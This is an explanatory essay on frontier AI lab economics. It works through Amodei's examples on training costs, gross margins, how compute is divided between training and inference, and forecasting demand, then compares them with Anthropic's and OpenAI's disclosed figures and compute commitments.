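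Failed experiments raise a similar problem. A lab can't know in advance which experiments will fail, so customers of the models that succeed have to pay for all of them. That is a reason to count failures as part of GPT-5's cost, though someone could argue for leaving out an experiment that changed nothing about the model. Amodei's comparison to the drug industry supports counting them. He told Collison that a lab was a little like a drug company that develops one drug, then ten, then a hundred. Drug companies also have to recover the cost of their failures from the drugs they sell.

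Amodei didn't say whether the $1 billion in his example included failed experiments, data or researchers' pay. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that computing made up $8.3 billion of OpenAI's $15 billion research budget in 2025, and most of the rest was pay. If Amodei's $1 billion covered only computing, adding other costs in the same proportion would raise the model's cost to $1.8 billion and cut its profit from $2 billion to $1.2 billion.

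For OpenAI itself, including these costs turns a profit into a loss. Its spending on research computing grew about 2.3-fold in 2025, which implies that it spent about $3.6 billion in 2024. Its gross profit of $5.57 billion in 2025 was 1.5 times that amount. Using the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in 2025 instead gives about $4.6 billion for 2024 and an *mg* of 1.2. Amodei's claim therefore appears to have been true of OpenAI if one counts only computing and allows a year for the revenue to arrive, but including the rest of the research budget lowers *mg* to 0.71 and makes the claim false.

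Less information is available about Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training in 2025, when its gross profit was about $1.8 billion. The models that earned this profit covered the computing costs of their training if those costs were below $1.8 billion in 2024. They would have been if Anthropic's training costs grew more than about 2.3-fold between the two years. The company also had about $2.9 billion of expenses in 2025 other than training and inference, presumably including some researchers' pay.

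### Whether a lab can stop training

Patel objected that a lab can't collect the profit on its current model and stop, and Amodei agreed that training the next one is a large part of running a frontier lab. The lab in his example could save $10 billion by skipping the next model, but it would give up $30 billion of gross profit if that model earned at the same rate as the last one.

For a single lab, Patel's view of the accounts seems right. A lab can't choose *k* freely, because it has to spend roughly what its rivals spend, so its finances depend on *T*(*mg* − *k*). But *mg* still matters. If *mg* is 3, the lab gets back three times its training spending a year later, and investors have good reason to lend the money. If *mg* is 0.7, the lab loses money on every generation, and a larger model increases the loss. A lab may also become profitable before its training costs level off. Williams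 noted that Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

Some defenders of the labs go further than Amodei and say the labs are already profitable in the sense that matters, because customers pay more for an answer than it costs to produce. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* used the leaked accounts to make part of this argument. Zitron had often written that OpenAI lost money on its paying customers, which would mean that growth would only bankrupt it sooner. The accounts showed a gross margin of 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. A company that earns something from each customer can cover very high fixed costs if it grows enough. According to Obsolete, Zitron then argued that gross margin should include training costs, which is much the same as Patel's point.

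The argument from growth is strongest when fixed costs do not grow. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold and its research costs grew about 2.5-fold. If both rates continued and the margin stayed at 43%, gross profit would overtake research spending in 2029, when research would cost about $700 billion a year. Obsolete did not claim that OpenAI's business was sustainable, and said that the company might never become profitable.

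People who think the labs' margins are high often point to the lower prices of open models, but the difference in price could mostly reflect a difference in cost. In 2026, cloud companies with no obvious reason to sell at a loss offered DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, for about $3.48 per million output tokens, while leading labs charged $12 to $25 for their flagship models. If the models cost about the same to run, the labs would be making a large profit on each token. But the flagship models are probably much larger. One rough estimate is that they use about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to process each token. DeepSeek's model uses 50 billion, and the cost of reading a token rises roughly in proportion to the number used. The same estimate still leaves a positive margin, since it puts the cost of reading a million tokens at about $1 and the labs charge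 $2 to $5.

Patel's objection is also weaker for the industry as a whole than for one company. If only one lab stops training new models, it loses its customers to the others. If every lab ran out of money to train larger models, customers would have nothing better to switch to, and the existing models could keep earning revenue for years. AI would therefore probably survive a financial crash, but the labs' investors might not. A lab could then profit on every answer it sold and still be unable to pay for the data centers it had already agreed to rent.

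## Dividing compute between training and serving customers

Amodei gave Patel a second example to show how a lab's profit depends on the way it divides its compute between training and inference. In it, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training and half for inference. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion.

Amodei said only that the gross margin on inference was "more than 50%". His numbers imply (150 − 50) / 150, or 67%.

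### When the lab makes a profit

Let *C* be the lab's yearly spending on compute, with *s* again the inference share and *g* the gross margin. The lab spends *sC* on inference. This cost is a fraction 1 − *g* of revenue, so revenue is *sC*/(1 − *g*). Subtracting the whole compute bill gives:

profit = *C*[*s*/(1 − *g*) − 1]

The lab breaks even when *s* equals 1 − *g*. It makes a profit when its training share, 1 − *s*, is smaller than its gross margin. In Amodei's example the training share is 50% and the margin is 67%.

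The lab has only partial control over *s*. Amodei said a lab chooses how much compute to buy and may have a target for dividing it, but the actual division "gets determined by demand". If customers want less than the lab expected, the spare chips go to research. If they want more, chips move from research to inference. The table shows what happens to the lab in his example at different levels of demand.

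| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Research share | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | 70% | −$10 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | 67% | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | 50% | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | 30% | $110 billion |

The compute bill is the same in every row, so each extra dollar of revenue is a dollar of profit. The most profitable year, with revenue of $210 billion, is also the worst for research, because the lab has only $30 billion of compute left for training instead of the $50 billion it had planned.

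Amodei told Patel that the lab would be unprofitable with "less demand than $50 billion", apparently meaning $50 billion worth of inference, because research would then take more than half of the compute. On his own numbers, the break-even point is lower. A lab with $120 billion of revenue would use $40 billion of compute for customers and $60 billion for research, and would still make $20 billion. It would lose money only if revenue fell below $100 billion, a third less than it expected. Amodei's statement would be correct if the gross margin were exactly 50%, since $50 billion of inference would then bring in $100 billion, just enough to cover all the compute.

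The margin therefore matters a great deal. At a margin of 55%, the same lab would expect revenue of $111 billion and would lose money if revenue fell more than 10% short of that.

### Salaries and other costs

If *F* is the total of the costs that Amodei's example leaves out, profit becomes *C*[*s*/(1 − *g*) − 1] − *F*, and the lab needs revenue of *C* + *F* to break even. For example, if salaries and other costs come to $20 billion, the lab needs $120 billion of revenue instead of $100 billion, and it can use at most 60% of its compute for training instead of 67%.

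$20 billion is a realistic figure for staff alone. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.711 billion, including $1.1 billion paid in shares. That is about 17% of the $9.9 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure.

Anthropic's other costs are much larger. For the first nine months of 2026, Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion and compute spending of $18.8 billion. Revenue was about $33 billion, so costs other than compute must have been between $15 billion and $16 billion, more than 80% of compute spending. Part of this is probably the share of Claude sales that cloud companies keep.

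If Amodei's imaginary lab had other costs of $80 billion, it would need $180 billion of revenue to break even, so it would have to use 60% of its compute to serve customers. If it split its compute evenly between customers and training, it would lose $30 billion. Some of these other costs should grow more slowly than compute, but the cloud companies' share rises with sales. Amodei's condition that the margin must exceed the share of compute used for training is therefore necessary for a profit but far from sufficient.

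### Why Amodei expects a split near the middle

Amodei argued that a lab that used all its compute for training would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. A lab that never trained another model, he said, would fall behind and lose its customers. He concluded that labs would settle between these extremes, "not 5%, not 95%", and chose 50% as a round number.

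The first part of this is not always true, since the startup Safe Superintelligence has raised money at rising valuations without a product to sell. But a company that needs $100 billion every year would have much more trouble finding investors willing to wait.

Amodei said a lab would not put well over half of its compute into training because returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in training compute improves a model by roughly the same amount. Going from $5 billion to $50 billion in training spending improves it about as much as going from $50 billion to $500 billion. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% multiplies training compute by only 1.4, which gives about 15% of the improvement from a tenfold increase. Amodei said compute was growing threefold a year, and at that rate a lab could get the same 1.4-fold increase by waiting less than four months.

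If customers are waiting, moving the $20 billion of compute to extra training also gives up $60 billion of revenue, which turns a $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss.

The best split also depends on how much more customers will pay for a better model, so logarithmic returns alone do not lead to an even split. Suppose a lab has total compute *C* and uses *T* of it for training, and the revenue from each unit of inference compute is proportional to *T*<sup>*a*</sup>. Its total revenue is then proportional to *T*<sup>*a*</sup>(*C* − *T*), which is highest when the lab uses a fraction *a*/(1 + *a*) of its compute for training. If *a* is 1, doubling the training compute doubles the revenue from each unit of inference compute, and the lab should use half its compute for training. If *a* is one half, it should use a third, and if *a* is 2, two-thirds.

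Amodei told Collison that drug companies might value a model ten times as highly after ten times the spending, which corresponds to an *a* of 1. This is consistent with logarithmic returns, since a small gain in ability can be worth a lot to a customer. The calculation is crude because it assumes training pays off immediately and ignores what rivals do. It still gives a reason for Amodei's 50%, but also shows that the right figure could easily be different.

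### Patel's objection

Patel objected that Amodei was treating research's 50% share of compute as a constant. He argued that if AI is progressing fast, and more compute makes it progress faster, a lab should put more than half of its compute into research and accept not making a profit. Amodei answered that the next $20 billion might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He added that he was talking about diminishing returns only "after you're spending $50 billion a year". Patel replied that even the diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high.

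Amodei's answer counts against the idea that a lab should spend nearly everything on training, but it does not show that the lab will make a profit. He offered two alternatives, serving customers and hiring engineers, and only the first brings in revenue. A lab that hired engineers would replace one research expense with another.

He also did not show that the best training share is lower than the gross margin. Patel in effect argues that *a* could be well above 1 when models are close to a country of geniuses. If *a* were 3, the best training share would be 75%, and a lab with a 67% margin would lose money. A lab could also buy more compute to do more research while keeping its customers. For example, it could buy $200 billion of compute, use $50 billion of it to serve customers and $150 billion to train, and ask investors to cover a $50 billion loss.

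Amodei told Patel he expected the share of compute spent on training to end up below the margin, but this was a forecast and did not follow from logarithmic returns. The best argument for it is that a lab with a much better model can charge more for each chip's work, which raises the margin. Labs can then keep the extra money as profit or spend it on research, and how they divide their compute gives some evidence of which they choose.

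### How labs have divided their compute

Epoch AI estimated most of the public figures, some from press reports and others from company filings. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI. The best available figure for Anthropic in 2026 is in Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

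| Lab and period | Share of compute for research and training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | Epoch AI, from company accounts |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 95% | Epoch AI, from company accounts |
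| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | probably more than two-thirds | Downing, on the S-1 |

Amodei's rule explains Anthropic's 2025 losses well. Anthropic used 60% of its compute for training and had a gross margin of 40%, so its compute bill exceeded its $4.5 billion of revenue by $2.3 billion, before any other costs. In 2024, no division of its compute could have made it profitable. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz cites a gross margin of −94% for that year, meaning Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute to earn each dollar.

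The even split for OpenAI in 2025 is less certain. In the leaked accounts, 62% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft went to research, but OpenAI also rented compute from other suppliers and may have classified the cost of free users differently. Both 50% and 62% are above its audited gross margin of 43%, so the rule correctly implies a loss in either case.

Z.ai devoted 95% of its compute to research, the share Amodei had ruled out. It earned $27 million in six months and spent $192 million on compute, so most of the money had to come from investors. Z.ai's research share is not strong evidence against Amodei, because he was talking about labs that already spend tens of billions of dollars on training. A small lab can increase its training compute tenfold for a few billion dollars, and it has few customers to serve.

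Anthropic's 2026 spending is harder to reconcile with an even split. Its S-1 lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reported that the filing attributes most of this expense to research and development, with less than a third "estimated to serve Claude customers".

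R&D World puts total research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the same six months, but this does not give a more precise split between training and serving. The total is more than the whole compute bill, so it must include other costs, such as researchers' pay.

If less than a third of the compute served customers, that share cost less than $3 billion, and the gross margin was above 82% counting only compute costs. Training could then take well over half of the compute and its share would still be smaller than the margin. Anthropic's revenue was $7.3 billion more than its compute bill, although its other costs used up the difference. So the rule held, but with a much larger share of compute going to research than the 50% in Amodei's example.

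These comparisons are complicated by the fact that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude on their own compute for their own customers and share the revenue with Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this compute counts as the lab's own, since the lab may not be able to move it to research. If Anthropic's compute bill leaves some of it out, the true share of compute serving Claude's customers is higher than Downing's figure, and the margin is lower.

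### What research compute is for

In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, for *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Dylan Patel put the typical split so far at 60% for training and 40% for inference. He counts the Amazon servers that run Claude as Anthropic's compute, which may be one reason his inference share is higher than Downing's.

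He split the 60% into research, such as testing new designs and mixtures of data, which takes 50% of a lab's compute, and building the models it releases, which takes 10%. He said the first stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the lab had multiple gigawatts. At $12.5 million a year for each megawatt, that stage would have cost at most about $420 million. Epoch AI also found that final training runs were a small share of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

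Amodei assumed that raising the training share from 50% to 70% would produce a model 1.4 times larger. But Dylan Patel said that labs find it hard to coordinate all their chips for a single run, so most of the additional compute would probably go to more experiments. The returns on experiments may diminish faster than those on a larger model if the best ideas come first, or more slowly if one discovery makes every later model cheaper. The scaling results that Amodei relies on do not show which is more likely.

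### Revenue per megawatt

Dylan Patel's other figures allow an estimate of the margin without access to a lab's accounts. He said that a megawatt of compute costs about $10 million to $15 million, the same range Amodei gave. By August 2026, he said, labs were earning $30 million to $40 million a year from a megawatt of inference, and Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million. Tunguz calculated that the Anthropic figure implies a gross margin of 70% to 80%. A year earlier, the labs were still losing money, and OpenAI had once charged less for GPT-4 than it cost to run.

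The table uses a cost of $12.5 million. The last column gives the smallest share of compute that must serve customers for revenue to cover the whole compute bill, excluding all other costs.

| Yearly revenue per megawatt of inference | Gross margin | Inference share needed |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 58% | 42% |
| $40 million | 69% | 31% |
| $50 million | 75% | 25% |
| $75 million | 83% | 17% |

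A lab that uses 40% of its compute to serve customers falls just short of covering its costs at revenue of $30 million per megawatt, and covers them easily at $50 million. Dylan Patel thought revenue could reach $70 million to $80 million per megawatt, or more, by the end of 2027 if regulators and safety concerns did not stop labs from releasing their best models.

Anthropic's accounts are broadly consistent with these numbers. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 1.82 times its spending on compute. If each megawatt it rented cost $12.5 million, its revenue was about $23 million per megawatt. If only 40% of those megawatts served customers, its revenue was about $57 million per megawatt used for serving.

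### Moving compute from customers to research

As each inference chip earns more, a lab can serve customers with fewer chips and still pay its bills, and Dylan Patel expects labs to do this. He called his view "very non-consensus", since most people expect inference to take up most compute. He thinks a lab gains more from using its best model for its own research than from selling access to it, and that the main reason to serve customers is to pay for more training.

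Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel how shareholders would react if a lab moved compute from customers to training. A lab with 20 gigawatts that raised its training share from 60% to 70% would take two gigawatts away from customers. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, it would lose $200 billion a year. Dylan Patel thought executives and boards would still choose research because they expect more advanced AI to be far more profitable.

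Amodei's logarithmic argument is strongest here. Raising training's share of compute from 60% to 70% multiplies training compute by about 1.17. If the lab's total compute tripled every year, it would get the same increase in less than two months without changing the split. Paying $200 billion for that increase makes sense only if a short lead is extremely valuable, for example because the lab's models are already speeding up the research that produces the next ones.

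Dylan Patel said in August 2026 that the shift toward research had been under way for about three months. He reasoned that Anthropic was adding more compute every month while its monthly gains in revenue had leveled off, so a growing share of the new compute must be going to research. This does not follow if each inference chip was earning less, and Anthropic did cut prices that summer. Slower sales could also have left chips idle, which the lab then gave to its researchers, as in the first row of Amodei's table, where research grows because demand is weak and the lab loses money.

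Downing's figure is better evidence for a deliberate choice, because it covers the first half of the year, when Anthropic's sales were growing faster than ever. On Amodei's account, that growth should have reduced research's share of compute. But the share seems to have been larger than in 2025, though the two estimates come from different sources and may not count the same compute. Higher revenue per chip could explain how Anthropic served so many more customers without taking compute away from research.

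High compute prices can eliminate the profit in Amodei's example. Dina reported that about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Dylan Patel said that SpaceX had sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 million or even $40 million a megawatt. If a lab paid $25 million a megawatt for all its compute and earned $50 million from each megawatt used for inference, its gross margin would be 50%, and Amodei's even split between training and inference would leave no profit.

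## Buying compute before demand is known

A lab can move chips between training and inference fairly quickly, but it has to decide much earlier how many chips to have. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was therefore choosing how much compute it would have in 2027, before it could know how much its customers would want.

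### Amodei's bankruptcy example

Amodei started from Anthropic's run rate of $10 billion. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A lab that trusted this forecast could order $1 trillion a year of compute, starting then. Over the five-year contract Amodei assumed, the lab would owe $5 trillion. If its revenue turned out to be $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt."

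Amodei said the lab would also fail if growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He did not give the revenue for either case, but it follows from his growth rates.

| Growth over two years | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall on a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | none |
| Tenfold, then eightfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
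| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The long lead time makes the forecast much harder. A lab that is unsure whether revenue will grow fivefold or tenfold a year has to choose between $50 billion and $100 billion when planning one year ahead, and between $250 billion and $1 trillion when planning two years ahead.

Amodei's claim about the $800 billion case is probably too strong. A company whose revenue had just grown eightfold could well raise $200 billion, a quarter of its annual revenue. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised about as much as its annualized revenue. The fivefold case is much worse, because the lab would need to raise three times its revenue every year.

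The imaginary lab is also unusually fragile because it spends all its expected revenue on compute. In Amodei's other example, a lab spends $100 billion on compute and expects $150 billion in revenue. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion would order $667 billion of compute and would still make a profit if revenue were only $800 billion. Amodei made a similar point about Anthropic, describing its better margins as "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little."

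### Profit and forecasting errors

Amodei told Patel that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it, since demand determines how many of the lab's chips serve paying customers. A lab might therefore make a profit one year and a loss the next, which he contrasted with the usual picture of a startup that invests for years, gets big and then turns profitable at a single point.

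Patel asked whether Anthropic was predicting a profit because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei denied this and said demand was just hard to predict. He added that a lab that predicted demand exactly would be profitable every year. In his model, the profit comes from the high gross margin, and forecasting errors raise or lower that profit.

His rule also assumes that a lab cannot get more compute after placing its order, but labs can rent some at short notice for a higher price. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026 and, as Rijo reported, named the cost as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss. Ordering too little can therefore also cause a loss.

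### The choice as an ordering problem

Amodei's dilemma resembles the newsvendor problem, a textbook exercise in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The version below is only an illustration. Amodei did not calculate how much compute a lab should order, and he gave neither the method nor the odds used here.

Suppose a lab has settled its research budget and has a gross margin of 67%. Each extra dollar of compute for customers brings in $3 if there is demand for it, so ordering a dollar too little loses the lab $2 in profit, while ordering a dollar too much loses it $1. On average, the lab gains by ordering more as long as the chance of needing the extra compute is above 1/(1 + 2), or one-third. For any gross margin *g*, the threshold is 1 − *g*, so labs with higher margins should order more.

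Spare compute also has some value, because the lab can train models on it. If the lab values that research at 50 cents per dollar of compute, each excess dollar has a net cost of only 50 cents, and the threshold falls to one-fifth. But the lab still owes its supplier the whole dollar in cash.

The compute order with the best average result can also bankrupt the lab. The table uses three of the revenue figures from Amodei's example and assumes the lab spends $50 billion a year on research compute whatever happens. Each order is just large enough to serve one of the three levels of demand.

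| Yearly compute order | Profit if demand is $100 billion | Profit if demand is $250 billion | Profit if demand is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| $133 billion | −$33 billion | $117 billion | $117 billion |
| $383 billion | −$283 billion | −$133 billion | $617 billion |

Suppose the chances of the three levels of demand are 20%, 40% and 40%. The average profit is then $17 billion for the smallest order, $87 billion for the middle one and $137 billion for the largest. But a lab that places the largest order has a 60% chance of losing at least $133 billion a year, and it would probably fail before the contract ended. With the middle order, the lab has a 20% chance of losing $33 billion, which investors might be willing to cover, but it gives up $500 billion a year if demand reaches $1 trillion.

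Amodei described much the same compromise. He said a lab ends up able to support revenue of "hundreds of billions, not trillions", and accepts some risk of turning customers away and some risk of slow growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. In the illustration, a lab that wanted revenue to cover its compute bill nine times in ten could order at most $100 billion of compute, far less than the order with the highest average profit.

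A lab with too many chips might also rent them out. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, that SpaceX had told the SEC other customers would easily take up the compute it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic left, because compute was so scarce. Renting out chips would help a single lab that had misjudged its own sales, but if every lab had overestimated the demand for AI, they would all be trying to rent out spare chips at once.

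### Patel's objection and the gigawatt arithmetic

Patel could not reconcile this caution with Amodei's forecasts. He argued that if a country of geniuses was one to three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest, since employers pay about $50 trillion a year in wages.

Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. He thinks returns to compute are logarithmic, so the larger amount would give about half the improvement of a tenfold increase. Patel replied that the gain would be substantial if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also said that the world could not produce $10 trillion of compute for a buyer starting in mid-2027, and that even if it could, the buyer would go bankrupt if the country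 of geniuses arrived a year late, in mid-2028.

Amodei then argued that the industry as a whole was already doing what Patel wanted. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple each year. The last column multiplies these estimates by the price he gave, $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year.

| Year | Amodei's estimate for the industry | Cost per year |
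|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | about 100 gigawatts | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | about 300 gigawatts | $3–4.5 trillion |

Amodei concluded that the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". The 2029 figure supports this, but the 2028 figure is a little low. The 2028 figure comes closer if he meant the capacity companies add each year, as the word "building" suggests. The capacity added from 2026 to 2028 would then total 140 to 155 gigawatts and cost $1.4 trillion to $2.3 trillion a year.

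This arithmetic does not show that the industry's spending is safe. In Amodei's own slow case, revenue is only in the low hundreds of billions in 2028, when compute would cost at least $1 trillion a year. Some of that compute would belong to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have other income and could survive the loss. Other companies would be in the same position as the lab in his bankruptcy example. Anthropic's caution protects it, but others would still bear the losses if the industry's forecast is wrong.

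His point about timing answers Patel better. A lab that splits its compute evenly and has a 67% gross margin breaks even at two-thirds of the revenue it expected. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, the lab only breaks even if demand is no more than about two months late. With threefold growth, the limit is about four and a half months. To survive a full year's delay at tenfold growth, it would have to spend no more than a tenth of its expected revenue on compute. Amodei's estimate of one to three years for the country of geniuses is far less precise than a margin of a few months, so he can be confident that it will arrive soon and still be unwilling to bet the company on a particular year.

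### Rivals and the spreadsheet

Amodei said that by acting responsibly he meant thinking compute purchases through, not buying less. He had the impression that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not really understand the risks they were taking. He said they were doing things because "it sounds cool". He did not name the companies.

OpenAI had the largest publicly known commitments at the time. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, while the company earned $13 billion in 2025. Its best-known project was Stargate, a $500 billion plan. OpenAI expected to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

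These totals do not show whether OpenAI had done the calculation. A company could do the same calculation as Anthropic and still order more if it expected faster growth or had investors willing to cover larger losses. Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic was buying an amount "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying", so the difference in caution may have been smaller than his criticism suggests.

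### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic's disclosed commitments grew very quickly after the interview. The figures below do not all count the same things.

| Date of disclosure | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $50 billion | Planned investment in US infrastructure |
| September 2026 | at least $518 billion | Deals with six partners |
| 2 November 2026 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
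| 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |

The September figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw. Reports on the public October version gave different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range starting at $542 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, added chip leases to cloud contracts and reached as much as $750 billion. Part of the increase between September and November may therefore come from wider counting. Larger minimum payments to Google and Microsoft account for only about $24 billion of the increase.

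According to KSL, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion or had to pay it whether or not it used the compute. That share matches the total for Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and chip leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom ($161.2 billion). Most of the rest was for SpaceX, whose contract has an exit clause. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google, it has to pay the difference.

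The 80% figure does not apply to the later, larger total. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, was conditional or came with a right to terminate. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic therefore pays later if a data center opens late.

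The $213.8 billion gives Anthropic less freedom than it may seem to, because the conditions that Anthropic listed concern whether a supplier can find financing, a building or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of its contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Losing that contract spending could leave Anthropic short of compute when demand is high, but Anthropic could not use the condition to cancel because demand is low. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the flexible spending at only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the year from October 2026. The total leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic also expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

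### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic has one large computing contract that it can leave quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all. It also reports that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. By October they had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity in December.

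They kept the 90-day clause but delayed when either side could first use it. Cape Fear Advisors found that neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. After that, if demand disappoints, Anthropic can stop paying about $37 billion a year within three months, which in Amodei's terms makes a forecasting error much less dangerous.

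But SpaceX has the same right. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term. SpaceX also trains its own models, and it could take back the compute just when Anthropic's customers want more. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SpaceX could give notice before the replacement capacity is ready. SpaceX would lose a great deal of income, though. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*.

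### How suppliers back the financing

Anthropic does not need the money for all this equipment in advance, because lenders pay for much of it and suppliers promise to cover some of the lenders' losses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years. A company set up for the deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips, and repays the lenders out of Anthropic's rent.

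If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers what lenders are still owed on $30 billion of the debt, reportedly up to a limit of $29 billion. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of this protected debt and 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion of unprotected debt, which the company repays last.

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Five data center projects with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts borrowed about $15.2 billion. Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

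The chips required roughly three times as much debt per gigawatt as the buildings, so it helps to order them later, when demand is easier to forecast. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, the company secures data center space early but postpones its chip commitments "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Forlini put Anthropic's payments under the program's five-year leases at $125.2 billion, or about $25 billion a year.

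Broadcom also agreed to let Anthropic postpone rent on its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract allows Anthropic to pay up to $42 billion of this rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Interest is normally 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash. At that rate, a billion dollars of rent postponed for three years would grow to about $1.3 billion. Postponing rent gives Anthropic time if revenue is late, but leaves it owing more if the revenue never arrives.

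Rijo reported that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic removed from the public version of the contract. If Anthropic missed those targets because it had overestimated demand, it could lose the funding when it most needed it.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute, since investors lent nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its run rate was below $9 billion. By October, credit may have been harder to get. Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers. He had an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out compute. But Anthropic also warned investors that some of its suppliers might be unable to borrow and might deliver late or not at all.

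### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Kahn reported that business customers who pay for what they use provided about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many can reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, only 15% of what it has to pay suppliers in the year from October.

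Amodei told Patel that Anthropic could rely on its revenue because businesses are "less fickle" than consumers. That has been true so far, since existing customers greatly increased their spending in 2026. But their contracts do not require them to keep spending, and Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum payments over several years.

### Whether the commitments fit Amodei's caution

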